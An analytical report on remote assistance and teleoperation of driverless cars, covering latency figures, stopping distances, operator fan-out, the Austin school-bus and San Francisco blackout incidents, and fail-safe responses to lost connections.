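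In 2019 Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested how delay affected 28 people in a driving simulator. *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters* reports that a delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make people drive worse. Varying the delay did not consistently make them worse, which is a little surprising given how much it worries engineers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the study as evidence that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a reasonable warning, but it goes slightly further than the result, since driving worse in a simulator is not the same as driving dangerously on a road.

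A driver in a simulator notices only the total time between turning the wheel and seeing the view change, so the 300 milliseconds should be compared with a round trip that includes the camera, the screen and the steering. That round trip took about half a second in the parked research car in Luxembourg.

### What the companies' figures measure

Markey asked the seven American companies for their average and worst-case delays, and five gave at least one figure. As far as the companies and Markey's office specify, the figures below are for one direction only.

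| Company | Milliseconds | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 | Median |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | Median |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | Usual range |
| May Mobility | 500 | Worst case |
| Nuro | 200 | Average |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 | Average |
| Motional, operator to car | 80 | Average |
| Zoox | 333 | Worst case |

Markey's office treats the Nuro and Motional figures as averages, though it does not say how the companies calculated them. Motional's two figures add up to a round trip of 380 milliseconds. The slower direction carries the pictures, which contain far more data than a reply. If Waymo's delay is the same both ways, its round trips take about 300 milliseconds from American centres and 500 from those abroad.

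These numbers are hard to compare. Waymo's figure is a median, which doesn't show how long the slower half of its messages take. A worst case is also hard to state for a radio link, because the link can always get slower until it drops out. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit a piece of information, so its figure may leave out delays from the camera and the screen, which together were far longer than the network delay in the Luxembourg tests.

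In its letter, published with Interiano's, Waymo argues that distance matters less than the network, because its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart yet have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer. Both have a point. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it needs at least 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to the Philippines. Distance could therefore explain about half of the extra 100 milliseconds, or more if the cables take a detour.

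For the work Waymo's agents do, the extra delay hardly matters. An answer takes "a matter of seconds", most of which the agent presumably spends looking at the scene and choosing a reply. Moving the agent from Michigan to Manila adds 0.2 seconds to the round trip, which is small compared with an assumed five seconds for looking and choosing. Markey's office concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. The 300-millisecond figure it uses comes from driving, but five of the seven companies gave figures for staff who don't drive. Tesla's operators sometimes drive, but the company gave no figure.

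### Twenty metres at 30 mph

At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres a second. If a remote driver has a round-trip delay of half a second and needs another second to react, the car travels about 20 metres before its brakes begin to act. At 2 mph it travels about 1.3 metres. The table compares these distances with those for a driver in the car who also needs a second to react.

| Speed | Driver in the car | Remote driver |
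|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.9 m | 1.3 m |
| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 6.7 m |
| 30 mph | 13.4 m | 20 m |
| 65 mph | 29 m | 44 m |

Once the brakes are on, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second on a dry road needs another 13 metres to stop from 30 mph. The remote driver therefore needs about 33 metres in all, compared with 26 for the driver on board.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it reached her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Slowing that much takes less than four metres of hard braking. With the delays above, a remotely driven car would have travelled 11 metres before the brakes came on, so it would probably have hit her at about 17 mph. A driver on board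 needs 7.6 metres to react at that speed, so might not have done much better.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reports that the girl had minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Both actions were useful, and neither had to happen within a second. Waymo likewise writes in its letter that its requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

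People can still drive cars remotely in traffic, as Vay's drivers do in Las Vegas and Baidu's do in Wuhan. A remote driver can make up for half a second of delay by staying another half second behind the car in front, which is about seven metres at 30 mph. That larger gap doesn't help when a child runs out from the side, inside the car's stopping distance. The driver can't respond in time, so a remotely driven car needs automatic braking on board.

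At walking pace, delay is seldom the main problem if the operator has a clear view and more than a metre or two to spare. When the operator is answering a question about a scene that isn't changing, such as whether painted lines apply, a delay of a few seconds doesn't change the answer. Delay matters again if the car keeps moving while it waits, or if the scene changes before the car acts on the answer.

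### What the picture leaves out

Delay is the easiest of the operator's handicaps to measure, which may be why Markey asked about it. The others concern situational awareness, which could be poor even with a perfect link. It is usually defined as noticing what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

A driver in a car can turn their head or lean forward to see round a pillar, but a remote operator sees only what the cameras cover and has to divide their attention between several pictures. Showing a wide view on a small screen also makes objects look smaller, so they seem further away and slower than they are. If a camera covers 120 degrees and its picture fills only 40 degrees of the operator's vision, everything appears about a third of its proper size. The operator may then drive too fast without noticing, or brake too late for a fence that looked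 further away.

Compression also removes detail. Nuro says its system adapts to network conditions to keep the delay down. Such systems generally do this by sending a coarser picture. The shorter delay may be worth the lost detail when the task is avoiding a parked lorry, but not when it is reading a sign. Flashing lights are especially easy to misread, because a lamp is dark for part of every cycle and may look switched off in a single frame. An agent can avoid that mistake by watching for several seconds or rewinding the video.

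A driver on board also feels things that no camera records, such as the car tilting on a slope, the wheels slipping on wet grass or a tyre touching the kerb. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* lists the lack of physical feel as a weakness of remote driving. Sound is easier to send, and Zoox lets its staff hear, as well as see, what the car's software detects.

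An operator who connects late also misses what happened beforehand. Tesla's operators can't connect to a car whenever they like. The company's software assigns them one that needs help, so the car is already in difficulty when they first see the street. A driver in the car would know that the road was a dead end, or that children had been walking towards a bus stop. Waymo's rewind function gives its agents some of that history, if they take the time to use it. Operators who watched continuously would have more of it, but they would spend long hours watching cars that mostly need no help.

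Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which suggests that it takes the problem of seeing through a screen seriously. I expect these tests to screen out people whose eyesight is too poor for the job, but they can't show whether someone with good eyesight will misread a particular scene.

### A stopped bus in Austin

Critics of remote assistance cite a case involving a school bus in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the bus was travelling west on East Oltorf Street when it stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no barrier down the middle. The weather was clear and dry.

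NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

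Shepardson writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Its account doesn't explain what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong.

Time pressure from the road is an unlikely explanation. The car was stationary with nobody inside, so looking for another ten seconds would have done little harm. The case is more troubling than a late reaction at 30 mph would be, because remote assistance ought to work well when the car is stationary, the weather is good and the question is simple.

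The NTSB does not mention delay over the link in its account, but Markey's office raised the possibility that the agent had received outdated information. A delay near Waymo's usual 150 milliseconds could hardly have been responsible, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. It remains possible that the picture froze for much longer or was too coarse to show the signals. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, warns against drawing conclusions before the investigators do, and expects their final report to take 12 to 24 months. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gives 12 to 14 months.

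This case counts against the companies' claim that their software rejects bad advice. The software stopped as a precaution and sent a question, but then accepted an answer that removed its reason for stopping. The lane ahead was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found no reason not to drive on.

To reject that answer, the software would have needed a check that didn't depend on the agent. It could, for instance, keep the vehicle stopped as long as the cameras detected anything resembling an extended stop arm. Or it could require two agents to agree before the vehicle passed a possible school bus. If each agent wrongly said "No" one time in a hundred, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong one time in ten thousand. The gain would be smaller in practice, because both agents would be looking at the same pictures.

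One case can disprove the claim that the software always rejects dangerous advice, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the software accepts it. The car also might not have waited even if nobody had answered. Waymo had already recalled its cars in December because a software problem contributed to them slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on. On 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether that recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo says its cars have improved significantly and have received no citations since March.

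None of these reports gives the number of other violations that involved an agent. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one on 25 March that the NTSB has added to its investigation. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. If an agent gave an equally wrong answer in a city without these cameras, it might never become public.

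### A fence, a barricade and a tree stump

Tesla's operators have had the opposite experience from the agent in Novi. They took control of the cars themselves, at low speed, and hit things. Electrek describes three such crashes:

| Place and date | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The software would not move the car forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
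| Austin, January 2026 | The safety monitor in the car asked for navigational help | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

According to Engadget, both Austin cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Both cars hit something even though the monitor could see the street directly. The Houston crash damaged property but injured nobody, and the car did not need a tow. Of Tesla's 22 crash reports, the one on the Houston crash was the first to list the operator as remote in the standard field for the driver.

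Delay may have contributed to the Austin crashes. At 8 or 9 mph, a remote driver with half a second of delay and a second of reaction time covers between five and six metres before the brakes act, which is a long way when the car is close to a kerb. But Tesla has published no delay figures, and it doesn't state in its crash descriptions when the operators noticed the fence or the barricade. In Houston the car was moving at walking pace, so the operator's view is a more likely cause than the delay, although someone in the driver's seat might also have missed a hidden stump.

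Crash reports leave out remote interventions that go well, so Electrek's observation that every intervention in a crash report ended in a collision is bound to be true. The Houston crash does look bad, because it happened about a month after the launch and Tesla had only three active cars there. But one failed rescue doesn't show how many succeeded, so the article shouldn't treat it as a sign of how often these cars need rescuing.

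Calculating a crash rate requires the total distance that Tesla's operators have driven remotely, which Tesla has not published. Even with that distance, three crashes would give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, or 1.6 to 11.7 using the five crashes that UA.News lists.

A fair comparison would set remote operators' crashes per mile against those of people manoeuvring out of similar places, because operators take over when a car is stuck, often somewhere tight or confusing. Tesla's software has trouble at low speeds too. In September 2025 one of its cars turned into a car park in Austin and hit a metal chain at 6 mph, and in May 2026 another did the same in Dallas at 5 mph. No remote driver was mentioned in either case.

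## How many machines one person can look after

Roboticists call the number of machines that one operator can look after at once the fan-out. A Tesla operator who is steering a stuck car away from a fence cannot help a second car at the same time, but a Waymo agent who has answered one car's question can turn to another straight away. Remote control with a fan-out of one may save travel but does not save labour.

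### Ten others in twenty minutes

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed fan-out as a measure of how many robots one operator can look after. It depends on the neglect time, *NT*, which is how long a robot works acceptably while its operator ignores it, and the interaction time, *IT*, which is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, count how many interactions fit into one neglect time. While the first robot runs unattended, the operator can serve *NT*/*IT* others, so the fan-out is *NT*/*IT* + 1.

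Suppose a delivery robot runs alone for 20 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs two minutes of help. During those 20 minutes the operator can help ten other robots, so the fan-out is 11 robots per operator. Each robot needs the operator for two minutes in every 22, or 9.1% of the time, and dividing 1 by 0.091 gives the same number. A home humanoid under direct control has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

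The number of robots one person can look after, or fan-out, depends on what counts as acceptable performance. A robot that stops safely when it gets stuck has a much longer neglect time (how long it can be left unattended) if the standard is safety than if it is punctual delivery. A company that quotes a fan-out should therefore state which standard it used.

A slower robot also has a higher fan-out, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich warn that this can be a false gain, and an experiment in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* supports this. When Olsen and Wood halved the speed of a simple simulated robot, the average number that one person kept moving roughly doubled, from 1.21 to 2.54, so together the robots would cover about the same ground as before.

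### Why eleven is too many

Crandall and colleagues call the formula an upper bound, and it applies only to identical robots that work independently of each other. An operator with 11 delivery robots would have no spare time.

Switching between robots takes up some of that time. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the command. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. If the operator needs an extra minute to work out why a robot has stopped, the interaction takes three minutes and the fan-out drops to 7.7. Choosing a robot also takes longer when there are more to choose from, so adding robots raises the interaction time for all of them.

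The formula also assumes that only one robot needs help at a time. In practice, two will sometimes stop together, and one will have to wait. Slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, list three kinds of waiting for drones: while the operator solves the problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation. The slides summarise a study by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, which found that counting these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. A 67% cut would reduce the 11 delivery robots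 to about four, and a 36% cut would reduce them to about seven.

### From one robot to nine

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out by having groups of eight people race each other for cash prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, others bounced off and kept trying, and the most capable planned a path around any obstacles within sensor range. The table shows how many robots a participant kept moving on average.

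| Robot's response to an obstacle | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, ranged from about one to nine, even though the participants had similar skills and used the same controls. It depends heavily on the robot, the surroundings and even the screen, so a ratio that works in the wide streets of Phoenix may not work in San Francisco. These figures are also probably optimistic, because the simulated robots never crashed, nobody worked for more than two hours, and participants were competing for prize money. In earlier trials without prizes, some participants barely tried, and fan-out was often lower than they could have managed. Those trials are a closer match for an agent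 working a nine-hour night shift.

Other experiments give a similar range. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for drone pilots, used the formula to plan its tests. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control of one took about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The researchers chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 for the tests.

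Supervising more robots has drawbacks even below the limit. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed their way through cluttered scenes. Guiding them one at a time could have taken up to 100 minutes for 20 scenes, compared with 25 minutes in parallel. But when guided in parallel, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often. In *From One to Many* (2024), people rated a task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions.

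### Ninety hours without an incident

An operator can also have too little to do. If someone watches 11 machines and each fails without warning once in 1,000 hours on average, they will see a failure about every 91 hours, or roughly once every 11 eight-hour shifts. People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to look out for an occasional double jump of a clock hand, and within half an hour they were missing more of the jumps than at the start.

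This problem doesn't show up in fan-out, which counts the time an operator spends helping a machine but not the time spent watching it. With a neglect time of 1,000 hours and two minutes of help, the formula gives 30,001 machines per person. Nobody could look after that many if they had to notice trouble without being alerted.

Even an operator who notices the trouble may not understand it. Engineers call operators "out of the loop" when they have taken no part in the machine's recent decisions and have to reconstruct them. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) studied this with 28 participants and eight real robots. It concludes that giving each operator a separate, specialised job may not be best, because some overlap makes a team more flexible and increases trust. The finding concerns teams, not how long one person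 can stay alert, but it suggests that operators do better when they take some part in each other's work.

Remote assistance removes most of the need to watch, because the car contacts the agent. But many cars can do so at once, and an idle team can become overwhelmed within an hour. A hurried agent has less time to rewind the video or take a second look, and the company's emphasis on handling time may add to the pressure.

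### A thousand cars and seventy agents

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator looking after ten robots that are learning tasks such as handling test tubes would be busy, on average, between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis has 70 agents, who each need one minute to answer a request. A car that sends a request stops until it gets an answer.

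On an ordinary day, each car drives for 60 minutes between requests, and each request takes an agent one minute to answer. Each car therefore makes a request every 61 minutes, so the fleet of 1,000 makes about 16 a minute. This keeps about 16 of the 70 agents busy and leaves about 54 free.

Then something happens that every car has trouble handling, and the driving time between requests falls to ten minutes. If nobody had to wait, each car would send a request every 11 minutes, after ten minutes of driving and one with an agent. The fleet would then send 1,000/11, or about 91, requests a minute, but 70 agents can answer only 70. Each car therefore gets an answer every 1,000/70, or about 14.3, minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes, spends one with an agent and waits for the other 3.3. With 70 cars joining the queue every minute and each waiting 3.3 minutes, about 230 cars are standing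 in the street at any moment, in addition to the 70 that agents are helping.

Fan-out gives the same answer more quickly. With ten minutes of neglect time and one minute of interaction, an agent can serve 11 cars. Seventy agents can serve 770, which leaves 230 cars unserved.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Agents busy | Wait for each request | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | None | 0 |
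| 20 | 48 | None | 0 |
| 14 | 67 | None | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 3.3 minutes | 230 |
| 5 | 70 | 8.3 minutes | 580 |

No queue forms until the interval drops to about 13 minutes, and then the queue grows fast. Before that point, a manager who looked only at waiting times would see nothing wrong as demand quadrupled.

This model averages over all minutes and cars, so it leaves out the short queues that form by chance when nearly all the agents are busy. But chance alone could hardly cause a queue on an ordinary day, and the main risk comes from requests that share a cause. If the cars' requests were independent, the number of busy agents would seldom differ from 16 by more than a dozen, and a staff of 70 would look excessive.

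The model also understates delays because it assumes that a waiting car doesn't affect other traffic. In practice, it may block other cars, which then send requests of their own. Confusing scenes may also take longer to assess. If each answer took two minutes instead of one, the wait at a ten-minute interval would rise from 3.3 minutes to 16.6.

### The evening of 20 December

The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025 began with a fire at a PG&E substation. Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that it detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm it began to recall some cars, but only because its depots were losing power. An hour later it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

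Around 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals surged, and cars still waiting for an answer stood at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun had just set and traffic was getting worse, and either may have contributed.

At 5:46 pm Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later. That stopped new rides, but the cars already out still had to get off the road. Mawakana wrote at 8:24 pm that all the reported locations were clear and that her teams had cleared them before 7 pm.

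SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives the fullest account of the harm in its summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026. At least three Waymos directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The same surge had therefore overwhelmed both the agents who advise cars and the staff who answer first responders' calls.

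Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, emphasises that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 long stops, not all of them at dark signals. Even if they all had been, at least three in four crossings would have gone without one. But the long stops were concentrated in a few hours and a few neighbourhoods. A Ukrainian article, GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarises a Fast Company investigation that found six Waymos blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocking the road at Alamo Square.

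### Fifteen hundred stops, not cars

SFCTA writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but this must be a count of stops, not cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, and Waymo counted 829 in the affected area. There were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two for each of those cars. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials used the number to mean stops at the hearing. The 63 retrievals SFCTA reports are 4% of the stops, which fits Waymo's report that over 96% ended with the car driving on.

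At a conference with the regulator on 9 January, Waymo claimed that its data on stops were confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo voluntarily published the total three weeks later, but it still has not told the city how long the cars blocked traffic.

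### Whether the network failed as well

The blackout also knocked out mobile phone service in places, and several experts told reporters that the cars might have lost contact with their agents. Smith offered this as one of three guesses in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. His second was that the agents had answered but the cars had rejected every suggestion. His third was that the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can lengthen delays far more than a staff shortage would.

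Waymo's explanation, a backlog of requests, is closest to the third. It is at least partly right, because the company could not have recorded a surge if most requests had failed to arrive. But a car with no signal can't send a request, so patchy coverage could have lengthened some stops without showing up in Waymo's figures. Waymo does not mention the mobile network in its filing. Extra agents would have shortened the backlog but could not have helped a car that was completely cut off.

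Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He is right to the extent that Waymo kept its service running for almost six hours after the first signals went dark. But the software also contributed, because confirmation requests that are harmless from 50 cars can block traffic across a city when 800 cars send them on the same evening. Waymo concedes that it introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was much smaller, and is now adapting them to its current scale.

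### Remedies and what they cost

In the example above, preventing a queue would take 91 agents at a ten-minute interval and 167 at a five-minute interval. Only 16 are busy on an ordinary day, so the company would be paying up to 151 people to wait. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and both she and Koopman favour additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. An on-call reserve would be cheaper than a permanent night shift, but its members would need to practise regularly and be able to log in within minutes.

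The number of agents on duty can also be misleading, because Waymo certifies its agents for particular types of question. If only 35 of the 70 agents in the example could answer questions about dark signals, each car would wait 17.6 minutes. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published its worldwide staffing and fleet size two weeks earlier. It also declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

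Another remedy is to answer the most urgent requests first, and Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system. Triage changes who waits without shortening the queue. If a tenth of the requests in the example were answered immediately, the wait for the rest would rise from 3.3 to about 3.7 minutes. The longer wait is worthwhile if the urgent requests include one from a car in front of an ambulance.

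The hard part is ranking the requests. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a system that ranks robots by lack of progress and so keeps directing the operator to one with a broken wheel, which the operator would do better to abandon. Similarly, the robotaxi that has waited longest may be stuck behind another robotaxi, and then answering it achieves nothing. Smith noticed this in the pictures from San Francisco and argues that companies need to manage such cars as a group.

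Cars could also send fewer requests. If the software in the example dropped half of its requests during the blackout, the interval between them would rise from ten minutes to 20, and the queue would disappear without extra agents. This is the cheapest remedy, and it reduces the number of requests that caused the queue. However, a car may cross a junction where an agent would have told it to wait.

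Waymo's staff can now also tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power, which gives every car there the context it needs to cross intersections with fewer requests. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals triggers an alert so that the company can react sooner. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that such commands help with groups of military robots because an operator's effort grows with the number of robots if each needs its own order, whereas one order can serve many.

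One mistake can then affect many cars too, because someone who marks the wrong area misleads every car in it, not just the one car that an agent's wrong answer would affect. Even a correct instruction will not suit every junction. During the December blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could drive off when an officer wants it to wait.

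None of these measures moves a car that can't drive. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that, over the July holiday in 2026, Waymos idling in gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Cars like these join a second queue, for field crews, which has its own limits. Assuming 20 minutes each, December's 63 retrievals would have taken 21 hours of work, and the crews would have had to travel through the same traffic.

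A company can also take its cars off the road before the requests arrive. The regulator's staff have pressed Waymo to plan for disruptions, and in May Waymo supplied further procedures for keeping riders safe during them (CPUC, 2026). On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service only after several cars had become stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, it suspended the service in advance and indefinitely (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). The suspension left passengers without rides but kept the cars out of the way. A company can suspend service ahead of a forecast storm, but not ahead of a substation fire or an earthquake, which come without warning.

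## What a machine should do when the connection is lost

A machine that loses its connection, as some Waymos may have during the San Francisco blackout, has only its onboard software to rely on. Its designers must therefore decide in advance when it should treat the connection as lost and what it should do then.

### Counting missed signals

A machine's software has to infer that the link is lost when signals stop arriving. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short signal that the operator's workstation sends at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, the machine treats the link as lost and starts its planned response.

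A shorter time limit makes the car react sooner to a lost link but causes more false alarms. Suppose the workstation sends ten heartbeats a second and the radio loses 1% of them at random. A car that reacts to three missing heartbeats in a row needs about 0.3 seconds to notice a lost link, during which it travels four metres at 30 mph. But three in a row will also go missing by chance about once every 28 hours (0.01³ × 36,000 heartbeats an hour), and the car will stop unnecessarily. If it waits for five, false alarms fall to about one in 32 years, but the car travels 6.7 metres before it reacts. False alarms are more frequent in practice because an obstacle that blocks one heartbeat, such as a bridge, usually blocks the next few as well.

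Setting two limits can soften the compromise, so that the car slows down after a short gap and begins its full response only after a longer one.

Heartbeats can also keep arriving when the link is no longer usable. They contain very little data, so they may get through when video doesn't, and the operator may keep steering by a frozen picture, mistaking it for a street where nothing is moving. Or the link may fail in only one direction, so that the car still receives commands from an operator who can no longer see the road. To catch these failures, engineers put timestamps on pictures and commands. The car can then discard commands that are too old, and treat the link as lost if the workstation stops confirming that new pictures have arrived.

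### Freeze, stop, return, wait or carry on

Each of the common responses is right for some machines and dangerous for others.

| Response | Right for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at once | A surgical robot, if bedside staff can withdraw the instruments | A car on a freeway |
| Stop in a safer place | A driverless taxi whose own sensors still work | A remotely driven car without driving software, which would change lanes blind |
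| Return to the start | A survey drone over open fields | A drone inside a building, if it first climbs to a preset height |
| Wait for the link to come back | A rover on Mars | A drone with little battery left |
| Carry on with the task | A ship on the open sea that can avoid collisions by itself | A remotely controlled bulldozer near people whom only its operator can see |

Designers often combine these responses. A drone might hover for half a minute in case the link comes back, then fly home, or land where it is if the battery won't last the trip.

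The right response can also change from one minute to the next. A home humanoid can freeze if it is folding a towel, but if it is helping an elderly person out of a chair, it should carry on until that person is standing steadily or sitting down again. A fixed rule cannot cover both cases, so the robot needs onboard software that can detect which one it is in.

### Driving only where the car can stop

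Companies that drive cars remotely have mostly tried to avoid losing the connection by measuring mobile coverage and driving only where it is good. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that this can't make a car safe, because a car maker doesn't control the phone masts or how many people use them. They propose deciding where a car may go based on what it can still do after the connection fails.

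Brettin and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle. The car calls a remote operator, who guides it through the site and then hands control back. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to fall back on its own software, which was never designed for construction sites. If the software could handle them, there would have been little reason to call the operator. They remark that some would call this a paradox.

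Simply braking in a straight line after losing the connection can be unsafe on an urban road, according to an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers. They varied how hard the disconnected car braked and how fast the driver behind reacted.

A remotely driven car that loses its connection at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres. A driver behind at the same speed who takes a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 33 metres, and will hit the car unless the gap was at least 21 metres, or about a second and a half. If the disconnected car brakes at only 3 m/s², the driver behind has more time, but the car travels about 32 metres with nobody watching the road ahead. The car can choose well between hard and gentle braking only if it can detect what is around it.

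Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that a person may control a car remotely only in conditions where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. The manufacturer would specify one set of conditions in which the driving software can drive, and a second in which an onboard system, which may be separate from that software, can at least bring the car to an adequate stop. The second set can be larger because stopping is easier than finishing the trip. When the car approaches the limits of the second set, it either returns control to the driving software, if that can drive there, or begins its stop while it still can. Outside the second set, nobody can predict what the car will do if the link fails, which Brettin and colleagues class as an unreasonable risk.

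Their worked example is a highway with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The driving software can handle it in dry weather. The remote system, with its stopping function, can also handle rain, but neither can handle snow. In summer, the software drives until it starts to rain, and then an operator takes over. If the link fails in the rain, the car can still stop adequately. In winter, the authorities may refuse permission for the same road, even if the operator is an excellent driver in snow, because the rule concerns what happens when the operator loses the connection.

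The proposal would spare manufacturers from having to prove that a mobile network meets the safety grades for car components. But they would have to build a stopping system that, by the paper's own account, amounts to SAE level 4, because no driver is there to take over if it fails. A company that chose remote driving because full self-driving was too hard would therefore still have to solve part of the self-driving problem.

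I think Brettin and colleagues assign the burden correctly. One of them works for Vay, which drives cars remotely and would have to bear it. But their paper presents only a concept, with no stopping system or road test, and leaves open what counts as an adequate stop. To stop safely among cones and workers, a system also needs much of the perception that the driving software lacked.

One alternative is the "free corridor" method, in which the operator keeps enough clear road ahead for the car to brake if the link fails. This protects people in front of the car but not the driver behind. Another proposal is to plan routes and speeds according to network quality, which makes a lost link less likely but no less dangerous. German law has permitted remotely driven vehicles since 2025 and requires them to have a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it does not specify in detail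 how that function must work.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

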